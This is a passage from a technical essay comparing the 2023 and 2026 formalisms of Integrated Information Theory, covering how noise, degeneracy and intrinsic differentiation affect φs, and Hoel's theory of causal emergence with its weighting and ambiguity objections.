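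Barbosa and colleagues found the same kind of peak. With wires that transmit correctly about 88% of the time, one wire carries 0.72 ibits, eight carry 2.41 and 16 carry 1.77. They also modelled groups of simplified neurons with equal numbers of senders and receivers. At one noise level, the value rises from 0.72 ibits for one receiver to 2.90 for eight, then falls to 2.10 for 16. With more noise, the peak occurs at fewer receivers. They suggest that neurons could approach the best group size by changing the strength of their connections, but they tested this only in models with identical neurons and independent noise.

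### From intrinsic information to φs

None of these values depends on whether the system is integrated: two or more independent copy units have zero φs, whatever their intrinsic information. To find φs, IIT replaces the average probability in the logarithm with the probability that remains after a cut:

effect loss = p(s′ | s) × log₂[p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s)]

The cause loss has the same form, with q as the factor in front. In both cases, IIT sets negative values to zero.

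For the AND pair in 11, every partition causes a loss of 1 ibit per connection on both the cause side and the effect side. Albantakis and colleagues resolve such ties by taking the partition with the largest loss before division by the number of connections, so φs is 2 ibits. With r = 0.9, φs is 1.37 ibits. The majority trio in 000 has zero φs, like the AND pair in 00, because if two units agree, the third makes no difference. These φs values are also calculated from the formulas.

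Selectivity limits φs however well connected a system is. Cutting a connection averages over two input states, one of which is the actual one, so it can at most halve the probability of the receiving unit's state. Marshall and colleagues use this to prove that the loss from a cut, in ibits, is at most the number of connections it could affect. The same steps show that the loss is at most that number multiplied by the selectivity, which is a tighter limit for noisy systems. If the selected state has a probability of 0.01, a cut that could affect 18 connections loses at most 0.18 ibits. This supports their conclusion that high determinism and low degeneracy are necessary but not sufficient for high φs.

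Their examples of insufficient wiring use logistic units, which are also the units in most of the examples in the 2023 formalism. A logistic unit has the states −1 and +1 and adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a connection weight w. The probability that it is +1 after the update is

p(+1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × Σ w × input))

The weights of a logistic unit's inputs add up to 1, and the parameter k sets the slope of its curve. At k = 0 the unit would ignore its inputs and take either state with equal probability. As k grows, it gets closer to always following the weighted majority. If all its inputs agree, it follows them with probability 0.55 at k = 0.2, 0.88 at k = 2, 0.95 at k = 3 and 0.98 at k = 4. If inputs with three quarters of the total weight disagree with the rest, it follows the majority with probability only 0.88 at k = 4. A logistic unit is noisier when its inputs conflict, so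 k does not correspond to a single reliability r.

The three four-unit systems compared in the first section consist of logistic units with k = 3. Dividing each φs by the percentage of intrinsic information it represents gives 0.71, 0.63 and 0.70 ibits. The three systems thus have similar cause values, so the wiring accounts for most of the difference in φs.

Degeneracy matters even in the best connected of these systems. There, each unit gives a weight of 0.4 to one neighbour, 0.3 to the other, 0.2 to itself and 0.1 to the unit opposite. Calculating from these weights gives a probability of 0.82 that the all-off state leads to itself. But states with a single unit on also tend to settle into all-off, so the probability that all-off came from all-off is only 0.31. The weakest cut removes 0.91 ibits on the effect side and 0.34 on the cause side, and φs is the smaller value, 0.34. The cause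 value is low because threshold units pull different states towards the same outcome, even though no two units have the same inputs and weights.

In another example, Marshall and colleagues vary both noise and wiring within a network of eight logistic units. Units A to E form a ring of strong connections with weaker links across it, F connects mainly to itself, and G and H connect mainly to each other. G and H are very noisy, with k = 0.2, and the others have k = 2. To find the complexes, they calculate φs for every subset, treating the units outside it as fixed background. The network divides into three complexes, which are F alone with φs of 0.49, the group A to E with 0.12, and the pair G and H with 0.06.

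As the group grows one unit at a time, its intrinsic information rises at every step. But φs stays low until the fifth unit closes the ring, because every smaller group has a unit whose inputs can be cut without breaking a strong connection. The very noisy pair still counts as a complex, because a complex only needs a higher φs than the sets that overlap it. Noise alone therefore doesn't prevent a device from being a complex, although a noisy device will have a low φs.

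### Six-unit networks

Albantakis and colleagues compare networks of six logistic units with k = 4, all in the state where A is on and the other five units are off. In one network, A is a bottleneck through which the other units interact, and both its inputs from them and its outputs to them are redundant. This network splits into one complex of two units, A and b (lower case means a unit is off), and four complexes of one unit each. They explain that the state of the whole network has many possible causes and effects, so selectivity falls exponentially as a candidate system grows, and small sets have higher φs than large ones.

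Other wiring gives different results at the same k. Three strongly connected pairs with weak links between them form three separate complexes. A ring in which each unit copies the one before it forms a single complex of all six units, with φs of 1.74 ibits. A lattice of units with different connection patterns also forms one complex of six. In a slightly modified lattice, only four units form the complex, because their φs is 0.27 ibits and that of the whole network is 0.15.

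In the current theory, structure integrated information (Φ) is the sum of the integrated information of all the causes and effects that subsets of a complex specify, and of the overlaps among them. According to IIT, this sum is the quantity of consciousness. Φ is 7.65 for the ring and 11,452 for the first lattice, so low noise and little merging can produce a large complex but do not guarantee a high Φ.

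Albantakis and colleagues conclude from these examples that large complexes need specialised units that interact very effectively, which in their terms means low degeneracy and low indeterminism. They add that the cerebral cortex has highly specialised units and that neurons are thought to interact almost deterministically when background conditions are well controlled.

The examples support the claim about specialisation better than the claim about noise. All the networks have the same k, so none of them shows the effect of changing the noise while keeping the wiring the same. A fixed k also does not keep the amount of noise constant across networks, because every unit in the ring has one input and follows it with probability 0.98, while a unit with several conflicting inputs is less reliable. Some of the difference between the ring and the bottleneck could therefore come from noise that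 the wiring produces.

The ring also shows that noise by itself need not break up a large system. At its weakest cut, φs is 2 × rⁿ × log₂(2r), which matches the published figure for six units. Albantakis and colleagues remark that a longer ring would have the same φs, but by their formula this is exactly true only at r = 1. With k = 4, φs falls to 1.57 ibits for 12 units and keeps falling as units are added. The whole ring is still the complex, because every smaller part is an open chain with zero φs. Noise limits the size of a complex only where smaller sets are also integrated, as in the bottleneck network.

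Applying the 2023 conclusion to real systems, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi expect large systems with weak places to cut, or with much indeterminism or degeneracy, to break up into many small complexes. They include the cerebellum and computers among these systems. In the 2023 formalism, indeterminism can't be the reason a computer breaks up if its circuits work exactly as designed, because every row of its transition probability table has a single entry of 1 and its effect selectivity is at its maximum. Unless they adopt the 2026 formalism of Mayner and colleagues, they have to attribute the breakup of such a machine to degeneracy or to the way its parts are connected.

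## Intrinsic differentiation: why the 2026 formalism gives a deterministic system zero

In the 2023 formalism, a system that is certain to reach its effect state has the highest possible selectivity, and nothing in the formulas penalizes that certainty. Mayner and colleagues kept these formulas but argued that they capture only one of two requirements for intrinsic causal power. The revision adds a second quantity, intrinsic differentiation, which is an upper bound on φs and is zero when the effect state is certain.

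### The argument from a copy unit

IIT requires a system to have causal power over itself, and not only from an experimenter's point of view. Earlier versions of the theory took this to mean that each unit needs more than one possible state. According to Mayner and colleagues, a system must also "provide itself with a repertoire of alternative states".

Their example is a copy unit with r = 1 that is now in state 1. An experimenter can set it to 1 and then to 0, see it stay in each state, and conclude that it copies its own state. But if nobody intervenes, the unit was in 1 before and will be in 1 next. No other state is open to it, so in their view it makes no difference to itself.

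A completely random unit fails for the opposite reason. Both next states are possible, but its present state makes neither more probable. A system therefore has to leave more than one next state possible and also make one of them more probable. The 2023 formalism already measured how much a state raises the probability of another, and called this intrinsic information. Mayner and colleagues rename it intrinsic specification.

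The 2026 formalism combines the two requirements using IIT's existing principle of minimal existence, according to which "nothing exists more than the least it exists". The 2023 formalism applies this principle when it takes the lower of the cause and effect values. The 2026 formalism also uses it to define intrinsic information as the smaller of differentiation and specification, so a large amount of one can't compensate for a lack of the other. A deterministic system has no differentiation and therefore no intrinsic information, however strongly it specifies its next state.

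### The formulas

Let s be the present state and s′ the effect state, which is still the next state with the highest specification. Mayner and colleagues compare the actual probabilities of the next states with an imaginary distribution that puts all the probability on s′. They use the intrinsic difference again. Since the imaginary distribution is zero everywhere except at s′, only one of its p log(p/q) terms is left, 1 × log₂[1/p(s′ | s)]. The cause side works in the same way with the backward probability q and the cause state:

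effect differentiation = −log₂ p(s′ | s)

cause differentiation = −log₂ q(s′ | s)

The rest is a series of minimums:

effect information = min{effect differentiation, effect specification}

cause information = min{cause differentiation, cause specification}

ii = min{cause information, effect information}

φs = min{φc, φe, ii}

Here ii is intrinsic information, and φc and φe are the losses across the weakest partition, calculated as before. A single unit has no partition, so its φs is ii.

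Raising the selectivity, p(s′ | s), raises specification, which contains it as a factor, and lowers differentiation, which is its negative logarithm. Unlike entropy, which averages over all outcomes, differentiation concerns a single state. For a copy unit with r = 0.9, the row of the TPM has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but differentiation is only 0.15 ibits. The rare switch would give 3.32 ibits, but that value isn't used because specification selects the more likely outcome.

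Mayner and colleagues stipulate that the new measure must be zero for a perfectly deterministic system and rise as determinism falls. Because they assume the zero rather than derive it, the case for it rests on the argument about the copy unit. The uniqueness proof for the intrinsic difference doesn't support it, because that proof concerns how to measure the gap between two distributions, not which two distributions a theory of consciousness should compare.

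### The copy unit under three measures

The next table gives the noisy copy unit's effective information and its values in both versions of IIT, all calculated from the formulas.

| Reliability r | EI (bits) | 2023 value, r log₂(2r) (ibits) | Differentiation, −log₂ r (ibits) | 2026 value (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
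| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 0.744 | 0.18 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 2026 value peaks at 0.427 ibits when r = 0.744, so the copy unit with the highest φs makes an error in about one update out of four. (The published equations for this example label the selected state 0 although the unit is in 1, which appears to be a slip.) EI and the 2023 value are both highest for the perfect unit. For a small error rate ε, the 2026 value is about 1.44ε, so a copy unit that errs once in a million updates has roughly 1.4 millionths of an ibit. The value therefore falls gradually to zero at r = 1.

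Using the minimum rather than another combination matters less for this unit than one might expect. Multiplying specification by differentiation would also give zero at both ends, with the peak at r = 0.75. Any rule that gives zero when either quantity is zero will score an unreliable copy unit above a perfect one.

The new formalism treats noise and merging differently from the old one in the four-unit system of Marshall and colleagues, described in the first section. In the 2023 formalism, noise in unit D cut the system's intrinsic information from 4 ibits to 1.95. In the 2026 formalism, the deterministic system has zero, and the same noise raises the value to −log₂ 0.6 = 0.74 ibits. Making unit D duplicate unit A lowered the 2023 value to 1.5 ibits but leaves the 2026 value at zero. The duplicate gives the present state two possible causes, and so a cause differentiation of 1 ibit, but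 the next state remains certain.

Merging still affects noisy systems. With r = 0.9, the swap pair and the AND pair in state 11 both have a φs of 1.37 ibits in the 2023 formalism. In the 2026 formalism, the swap pair has 0.30 ibits and the AND pair has 0.05. The AND pair's high cause selectivity in 11 now lowers its φs, because it leaves a cause differentiation of only 0.05 and the 2026 formalism requires uncertainty about a system's past as well as its future.

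### A universe without chance

If every unit in a universe follows a fixed rule, every row of the universe's TPM has a single entry of 1. Any subset of the units can be a candidate system. To calculate the candidate's effects, IIT holds all the units outside it at their current states, so the candidate has exactly one possible next state. Next states that cannot occur have a specification of zero, so the effect state is the one that is certain to occur. (Its specification is also zero if every starting state leads to it.) The effect state has a probability of 1, so its differentiation is −log₂ 1 = 0, and φs is zero.

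The proof does not depend on how the units are connected or how many states merge. The result follows from the definitions, although Mayner and colleagues do not state it in this general form. In the 2026 formalism, a fully deterministic universe contains no complexes at the micro grain. A later section considers whether it could contain any at a coarser grain.

The same steps apply to deterministic parts of a universe that also contains noise. A candidate has effect differentiation only if at least one of its own units is unreliable in the current state. A source of random signals outside the candidate adds nothing, because the calculation fixes the source's current state before computing the candidate's next state.

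In 2014 Scott Aaronson objected that IIT gives a grid of inactive logic gates a Φ that grows without limit as the grid gets bigger. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, use the 2023 formalism to reply that the grid's experience would still be minimal, since it would never change and would consist of nothing but empty space. In the 2026 formalism, a grid of perfect gates has zero φs at the micro grain, so it has no experience and this reply is unnecessary.

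Even a very small error rate weakens this answer. Because the units' probabilities multiply, effect differentiation is a sum over units. Each unit with a small error rate ε adds about 1.44ε ibits. A grid of a million gates that each err once in a million updates would have an effect differentiation of about 1.44 ibits, which is higher than φs in most of the networks described so far.

### How much uncertainty a larger system needs

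Differentiation adds up across units, so a large system can have it even when each unit is very reliable. Mayner and colleagues consider a system of n binary units that goes to one particular next state with probability p and to each of the others with equal probability. Averaged over starting states, every next state is equally likely. The two quantities are then −log₂ p and p log₂(p × 2ⁿ), and intrinsic information is highest where they are equal.

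Independent units cannot spread their errors quite so evenly, but the formulas depend only on p and the average, so n separate copy units with rⁿ = p give the same values. The two quantities meet when n = d(1 + 2ᵈ), where d is the highest possible intrinsic information. For some values of n, d is a whole number.

| Number of units | Best probability of the effect state | Reliability of each unit | Highest intrinsic information (ibits) |
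|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.794 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0.871 | 2 |
| 27 | 1/8 | 0.926 | 3 |
| 68 | 1/16 | 0.960 | 4 |

As the system grows, the best joint state becomes less likely while each unit becomes more reliable. With ten units, a probability of 1/4 is still 256 times the average across all joint states, so the effect state stands out from the alternatives. Intrinsic information grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of units, whereas 68 perfect copy units have 68 ibits in the 2023 formalism.

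The revision also changes the size beyond which noise makes adding units pointless. With r = 0.99, the 2023 value of a set of copy units peaked at about 36 ibits near 100 units. Differentiation is only 1.45 ibits at that size but keeps growing as units are added, so the 2026 value peaks at 420 units with 6.1 ibits. Until then, each added unit raises the 2026 value by making the joint outcome less certain, which the 2023 formalism penalised as dilution.

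These figures are for intrinsic information; φs is zero for separate copy units. To study φs, Mayner and colleagues take the lattice of six logistic units that formed a single complex at K = 4 and vary K while keeping the wiring fixed. The 2023 examples lacked this comparison. The lattice splits into complexes of two units when K is below about 0.775, the value at which a unit follows unanimous inputs only about 68% of the time. Above that value, all six units form one complex.

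The split does not come from the new requirement, because differentiation limits φs only when K is above about 2.84. At that value, a unit follows unanimous inputs with probability 0.94. The original setting of K = 4 is above the threshold, so the lattice has a lower φs in the 2026 formalism than in the 2023 one. φs is highest at some intermediate K. The caption to the relevant figure must be mistaken in giving differentiation as the limit at low K, since it also describes differentiation as falling when K increases.

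In this lattice, too much noise breaks up the complex, as it would have done under the 2023 formalism. Too little noise lowers the complex's φs under the 2026 formalism, but doesn't break it up in the range that Mayner and colleagues describe. The complex may stay whole partly because extra units usually add effect differentiation, so smaller sets have no advantage on the effect side when differentiation limits φs.

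### Noisy rings

An exact formula is available for rings in which each unit copies the one before it. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, a preprint from October, derives it for n units with reliability r that are all in the same state:

φs = min{2rⁿ log₂(2r), −n log₂ r}

The first term is the 2023 value of φs for a ring, from the previous section. Tanabe proves that this value holds for every length, because the partition with the lowest loss per possible connection cuts exactly two links in a ring of three or more units. In a ring of two, several partitions tie, and IIT's rule for ties selects one that cuts both links. The second term is differentiation, the negative logarithm of the probability rⁿ that all the units copy correctly.

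The first term alone is highest at r = 1. With the second term, each length has its own best reliability below 1.

| Units in the ring | Best reliability of each link | Probability that all copy correctly | Highest φs (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.596 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.566 | 0.822 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.550 | 0.863 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 0.540 | 0.888 |
| 10 | 0.937 | 0.520 | 0.943 |

(The third column is calculated from Tanabe's figures.)

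As the ring gets longer, the highest φs approaches 1 ibit but never reaches it. In a very long ring the best r is close to 1, so log₂(2r) is also close to 1. If p is rⁿ, the two terms become 2p and −log₂ p, which both equal 1 when p is 1/2. Each link is then almost certain to work, but the chance that all of them work at once is one half. The best error rate per link is about 0.69/n, which for a ring of a thousand units is one error per link in about 1,400 updates.

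At a fixed low error rate, the formula also reverses the effect of length up to 68 units. With r = 0.99, φs in the 2023 formalism falls steadily from 1.93 ibits for two units to 1.00 for 68 and 0.26 for 200. In the 2026 formalism, it rises from 0.03 for two units to 0.99 for 68, then falls to the same 0.26 for 200.

Tanabe checked rings of two to five units with PyPhi, the software that IIT researchers use for these calculations, and found differences no larger than rounding errors. The software also reproduced the copy unit's peak. But the limit of 1 ibit applies only to rings, which are easy to cut. Ten units can have up to 2 ibits of intrinsic information, and a more densely connected network might lose more of it at its weakest partition.

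Tanabe mainly wanted to show that predictions from one state do not determine φs. Take two networks of three units at r = 0.75, with all units in the same state. One is a ring, and the other is a swap pair plus a unit that copies itself. Each next state is as likely in one network as in the other, so the two have the same differentiation and the same specification. But the ring has a φs of 0.49 ibits, while the other network as a whole has zero, although its pair alone has 0.66 ibits.

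### Whose alternatives count

The argument about the copy unit excludes alternatives that exist only because an experimenter can bring them about, but specification depends on those same alternatives. A perfect copy unit in state 1 has a specification of 1 ibit because its next state is twice as likely to be 1 as it is on average, and that average includes what would happen if someone set the unit to 0. Yet Albantakis and colleagues defend the average as part of the system's own perspective. The formula therefore treats the possibility of being in 0 as the unit's own when calculating specification, but as the experimenter's when calculating differentiation.

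One can defend the formalism by distinguishing two kinds of alternative. Specification depends on whether something else would have followed if the unit had been in another state, while differentiation depends on whether more than one state could follow from its actual state. A theory can consistently require both, but the distinction doesn't explain why a unit needs more than one possible next state to make a difference. On the interventionist view of causation, from which IIT takes the do operator, a light switch makes a difference to the lamp because moving it changes whether the lamp is on. The switch makes the most difference if it never fails, and less if it sometimes does.

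The choice of example also makes the premise look stronger than it is. A perfect copy unit never leaves its state, so it is natural to say that nothing else exists for it. But the swap pair alternates between 10 and 01, and a deterministic system of four units can pass through all 16 of its states in turn. These systems change state without outside influence, yet the formula gives them zero too, because only one state can follow at each step. That result is justified only if a system needs several possible outcomes at a single update, regardless of how many states it visits over time. This requirement fits IIT's practice of assessing one state at a time, but the copy unit provides no evidence for it.

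The 2026 formalism is also in some tension with the theory's starting point. Albantakis and colleagues grant physical existence to things that can take and make a difference "in a reliable way". The formalism does not contradict this, since it still requires specification, which noise reduces. But it does mean that a perfectly reliable thing cannot exist for itself, even though the theory uses reliability as evidence that something exists physically.

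Tegmark (2016), who is outside the group that develops IIT, had already listed vanishing for deterministic systems as a drawback when he compared 15 measures of integration in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*. Only one of the 15 has it. That measure is the information that the next states of two parts carry about each other once the present state of the whole is known. In a deterministic system the present state already fixes both next states, so the measure is zero. Tegmark was assessing measures of integration, not of consciousness, so Mayner and colleagues could reply that a deterministic system may be well integrated and still lack something else. Their formalism allows this, because φc and φe can remain high when ii is zero. The disagreement is then over whether the missing alternatives matter for consciousness, which can't be settled mathematically.

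Barrett and colleagues raise a further objection to the 2023 formalism that also applies to differentiation. IIT requires the probability of the next state given the present one, but that probability has no unique value if the next state also depends on earlier ones. For example, a deterministic unit might keep its state unless it was on at both of the two updates before the present one, in which case it switches. Someone who records only its present state, and weights every possible history equally, will find that it keeps its state with probability 0.75. The resulting table is that of a noisy copy unit with a φs of 0.415 ibits.

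Tegmark notes that including the past in the definition of the state removes a finite memory from a model. If this unit's memory sits in two further units and the description includes them, the system is deterministic and φs is zero. Barrett and colleagues add that averaging over histories does not always give a stable answer as the histories get longer. An incomplete description could distort φs in the 2023 formalism, but in the 2026 formalism it can raise φs from zero to nearly the highest value a copy unit can have.

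### Differentiation and indeterminism

The version published in April 2026 adds a paragraph to the October 2025 preprint that distinguishes intrinsic differentiation from indeterminism. Mayner and colleagues write that differentiation requires that alternatives be available, and that indeterminism is one mechanism that can supply them. The choice of grain is another, because a macro state that groups many micro states may have several possible successors even if the micro states behave almost deterministically.

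Effect differentiation is positive exactly when the effect state has a probability below 1. Once the units, states and time step are fixed, the source of that uncertainty makes no difference to the result. Mayner and colleagues write that differentiation "essentially captures indeterminism in the system". They regard it as part of the system and a condition of its existence, and reject the usual picture of noise as a disturbance from outside. They also connect this indeterminism with IIT's account of free will, in which true decisions require true alternatives.

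At the finest grain they look to quantum mechanics for this openness, especially to collapse models, in which the wave function supports several possible states and physical chance selects among them. They acknowledge that the interpretation of these models is disputed. If a deterministic account of quantum physics is correct, the zero result for a universe without chance applies to every micro system. Any differentiation in a brain or a computer would then have to come from describing it at a coarser grain and treating what that description leaves out as chance.

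## Causal emergence: whether a coarser description can remove noise and degeneracy

A coarser description can add randomness to a system, but Hoel and colleagues claimed in 2013 that it can also remove randomness. Grouping several micro states into one macro state removes any noise or merging within the group from the TPM. The macro TPM has fewer states, which lowers its maximum possible EI, but its EI can still exceed that of the micro TPM. Hoel and colleagues call this causal emergence. A survey of the field, *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), defines the amount of causal emergence as macro EI minus micro EI.

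To build the macro table, an experimenter sets the system to each micro state of a group equally often and adds up the probabilities of landing in each group. Macro EI then weights every macro state equally, however many micro states it contains. Hoel writes EI as size (log₂ N) times effectiveness (the normalised form of EI). Grouping always reduces size, so EI rises only if effectiveness grows by a larger factor than size shrinks.

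### Eight states grouped into two

Hoel's simplest example is a chain of eight states. Each of the first seven leads at random to one of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself.

| Present state | Next: each of states 1 to 7 | Next: state 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of states 1 to 7 | 1/7 | 0 |
| State 8 | 0 | 1 |

The first seven rows each have an entropy of log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits and the last has none, so the average row entropy is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits. Every column totals 1, so the mean row has 1/8 everywhere and an entropy of 3 bits. Determinism is 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits, degeneracy is zero and EI is 0.54 bits. (Hoel prints 0.55.)

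Let A stand for states 1 to 7 and B for state 8. A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so the transition table is that of a perfect copy unit and the EI is 1 bit, a gain of 0.46 bits. Size falls by a factor of 3, from 3 bits to 1, but effectiveness rises by a factor of 5.5, from 0.18 to 1.

The gain is larger in chains of this kind with more states. With 999 random states and one fixed state, micro EI is 0.011 bits, while macro EI is still 1 bit.

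Noise alone is not enough for grouping to raise EI. Hoel shows that no grouping can raise EI if the rows of the TPM are rearrangements of one another and all its columns have the same total. A noisy copy unit meets this condition, as do a swap pair with equally unreliable units and any number of separate copy units with the same r. Grouping raises EI in the eight-state chain because the noise is uneven, with seven states unpredictable and one predictable.

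### Grouping away degeneracy

Aaronson describes a variant without noise, in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1 and state 8 leads to itself. Determinism is 3 bits and degeneracy is 2.46 bits, so EI is again 0.54 bits. The same grouping raises it to 1 bit, this time by removing degeneracy.

The AND pair works in the same way. If 00, 01 and 10 are grouped into one macro state, "not both on", EI rises from 0.81 bits to 1. The macro table omits only distinctions that never affect the next state. Hoel and colleagues give a network of six AND gates in which grouping raises EI from 2.43 bits to 3 and lowers normalised degeneracy from 0.59 to zero. Each EI value is exactly three times the corresponding value for the AND pair.

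A system with neither noise nor degeneracy already has the highest possible EI for its size, so any grouping lowers it. Hoel discusses the objection that if the laws of physics take each state of the world to exactly one successor and never merge two states, causal emergence is impossible at the bottom level. He answers that whether physics is like this is an open question, and that the theory would still help scientists whose finest measurements are noisy. *Quantifying emergent complexity* adds that the condition could hold only for a model of the entire universe, which would leave nobody outside it to intervene. Both answers defend the usefulness of macro models, but they don't show that causal emergence would exist in a world whose complete micro description had no noise or degeneracy.

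### Macro descriptions as codes

Hoel explains causal emergence by comparing it with communication over a noisy channel. Like a system, a channel has a table that gives the probability of each output for each input. The amount of information that gets through also depends on how often the sender uses each input. Claude Shannon defined a channel's capacity as the most information that can get through under any choice of these frequencies.

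In Hoel's example, three inputs each produce one of three outputs at random, while a fourth input always produces the fourth output. A sender who uses all four inputs equally often puts 2 bits into each transmission, but only 0.81 bits arrive. If she uses any of the three unreliable inputs to send a 0 and the fourth to send a 1, she puts in only 1 bit, but all of it arrives, which matches the channel's capacity. A message of 12 binary digits then takes 12 transmissions instead of six, but it arrives without errors.

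According to Hoel, a macro description is a code of this kind. He defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI of any permitted description, and notes that this can't exceed the channel capacity of the micro table. A description can approach this limit by grouping states or leaving some out. In one of his chains, six of the eight states lead to any state at random, and each of the other two leads only to itself. EI is 0.63 bits for all eight states, but 1 bit for a model that contains only those two. Hoel counts this as causal emergence too, although the improvement comes from not testing six of the states. In an example with eight units, EI came closer to the channel capacity as he allowed more kinds of simplification.

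The comparison also exposes a weakness in the claim. A sender reaches capacity by changing how often she uses each input, without having to group them. Likewise, if an experimenter sets the eight-state chain to state 8 half of the time and to each of the other states 1/14 of the time, the micro state gives 1 bit of information about the next micro state, as much as the macro description does.

### The change of weights

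Aaronson's main objection is that weighting A and B equally does not weight the eight micro states equally, because A contains seven of them. He thinks the macro weights should be the sums of the micro weights, 7/8 for A and 1/8 for B. The macro value is then 0.54 bits, the same as the micro value, so there is no gain. The gain of the six AND gates disappears in the same way.

With matching weights, no grouping can increase the information, because the micro state determines the macro state but not the other way round. This is an instance of the data processing inequality. If all the groups have the same number of members, equal micro weights add up to equal macro weights, so the weights already match. EI can therefore rise only if the groups differ in size.

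Hoel sent Aaronson a five-page response, and Aaronson stood by his argument. Jansma and Hoel (2025) offer a later defence in *Engineering Emergence*. They point out that people find out what a light switch does by comparing "up" with "down", without counting the arrangements of atoms that make up each position. They argue that matching the weights would turn a macro experiment into a mere summary of micro experiments, and they prefer the equivalent of a separate randomised trial at each grain.

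This is a good reason to weight "up" and "down" equally when the question is about the switch, but it doesn't imply that a difference between two EI values measures a difference in causal strength. A drug that always cures a disease from which nobody otherwise recovers works equally well whether a trial treats half of the patients or one in eight. But knowing who received the drug gives 1 bit of information per patient about who recovers in the first trial, and 0.54 bits in the second. The eight-state chain has the same two EI values for the same reason.

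### Ambiguous interventions

An experimenter who sets a system to a macro state has to put it in one of several micro states, which may behave differently. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected to Hoel's account in 2022 on the grounds that such interventions are ambiguous.

Hoel explicitly allows dissimilar states in one group. In another version of his chain, states 1 to 7 all have different rows but still lead only to one another. Micro EI is 0.81 bits, because the next state now carries some information about which of the seven came before it. Macro EI is again 1 bit. With matching weights it would be 0.54 bits, so the grouping discards about a quarter of a bit. The ambiguity in how the system is set to A does no further harm here, since every way of doing so leads to A.

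Ambiguity matters more when members of a group lead to different groups. Suppose a chain has 16 states. States 1 to 14 each lead at random to one of states 1 to 15, state 15 always leads to state 16, and state 16 leads to itself. Here are two ways of dividing the chain into a large group and a small one.

| Large group | Small group | Chance of leaving the large group | Why the system leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
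| 1 to 14 | 15 and 16 | 1/15 | Every member has a 1 in 15 chance of leading out |
| 1 to 15 | 16 | 1/15 | State 15 always leads out and the other 14 never do |

The two macro tables are identical, with an EI of 0.82 bits compared with 0.54 for the micro table, so both count as causal emergence. (Keeping states 15 and 16 separate gives an even higher EI, 0.92 bits.) But if the large group includes state 15, the chance of leaving the group reflects only uncertainty about which micro state the experimenter chose. EI cannot separate that uncertainty from randomness in the system.

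In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, the preprint of *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2025) excludes such groupings with a test. He starts the system in every possible state, compares the macro predictions with the micro ones over five updates, and rejects the grouping if they ever differ. The group of 14 passes, but the group of 15 fails. The test answers the objection for any grouping that passes. Jansma and Hoel later dropped it, reporting that it made no significant difference to their results, but they do not show the data.

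### Causal Emergence 2.0

The revised theory replaces EI with a quantity called CP, short for "causal primitives", the name that Hoel gives to determinism and specificity:

CP = normalised determinism + specificity − 1 = normalised determinism − normalised degeneracy = EI / log₂ N

With equal weights, CP therefore equals the effectiveness from 2013. The revised measure doesn't multiply this by size, so a macro description is no longer penalized for having fewer states. The next table, calculated from the formulas, shows the effect.

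| System | Micro EI (bits) | Macro EI (bits) | Micro CP | Macro CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state chain | 0.54 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| AND pair | 0.81 | 1 | 0.41 | 1 |
| Two blocks of four states | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Majority trio, r = 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.82 |

In the two-block system, each state leads at random to one of the four states in its own block. Hoel uses a system of this kind to argue that EI misses real cases of causal emergence. As he makes each state more likely to lead to itself, the gain in CP shrinks, and it reaches zero when every state always leads to itself. There is never a gain in EI, as expected with groups of equal size.

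In the majority trio, each of three units takes the majority value of all three. The macro states are "mostly 0" and "mostly 1", and the grouping is unambiguous because all four states in each group have identical rows in the transition table. The grouping still loses a little information because the macro table treats next states 000 and 001 as the same, although 000 is stronger evidence of an earlier majority of 0. CP almost triples because the remaining 0.82 bits are a large share of the 1 bit that two states can carry.

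Hoel also presents CP as an answer to the objection about weights. In the two-block system, he takes the weights at both grains from the system's long-run behaviour, so they match, and CP still rises. But CP is the information divided by log₂ N whatever the weights are, and the information cannot rise when the weights match. For the eight-state chain, the information is 0.54 bits at both grains, and CP rises from 0.18 to 0.54 only because the divisor falls from 3 to 1. Causal emergence in the new sense meets Aaronson's requirement, but it is a weaker claim, because the macro description uses a larger share of a smaller capacity and the micro description still predicts at least as well.

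In the 2025 revision, several grains can also contribute, whereas in the 2013 theory the grain with the highest EI replaced all the others, including the micro grain. Hoel follows a path of groupings, each merging more states than the last, and credits each step with the change in CP. In one eight-state chain, four states have identical rows and together form a macro state that always leads to itself. CP rises from 0.66 to 1 by the time all four have merged, and further merging adds nothing.

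Emergent complexity measures how evenly the gains are spread along the path. If pᵢ is the share of the total gain that comes from step i, then

emergent complexity = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is zero if one step provides the whole gain. Hoel compares two chains of eight states that both end up as two groups of four. In one, all the members of a group have identical rows. The largest gain, 0.18 of a final CP of 0.41, comes at the last step, and the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the other, one member of each group behaves differently from the rest. More of the gain comes at earlier steps, and the complexity is 2.56 bits. The preprint gives 2.07 bits for this second chain, without any difference in how it describes the system.

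### Designing the grain at which a system gains

Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and a single path passes through only a few of them. Jansma and Hoel calculate CP for every grouping and compare it with the CP of every finer grouping that can be merged to form it. A grouping contributes only if its CP is higher than the highest CP among those finer groupings, and its contribution is the difference.

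Most groupings of states add nothing. One six-state system has a micro CP of 0.63. Merging its states into three well-chosen pairs raises the CP to 0.84, but another grouping into three macro states lowers it to 0.13. In a five-state system with one source, a cycle of two states and two sinks, only five of the 52 possible groupings contribute. The grouping that separates the source, cycle and sinks contributes the most.

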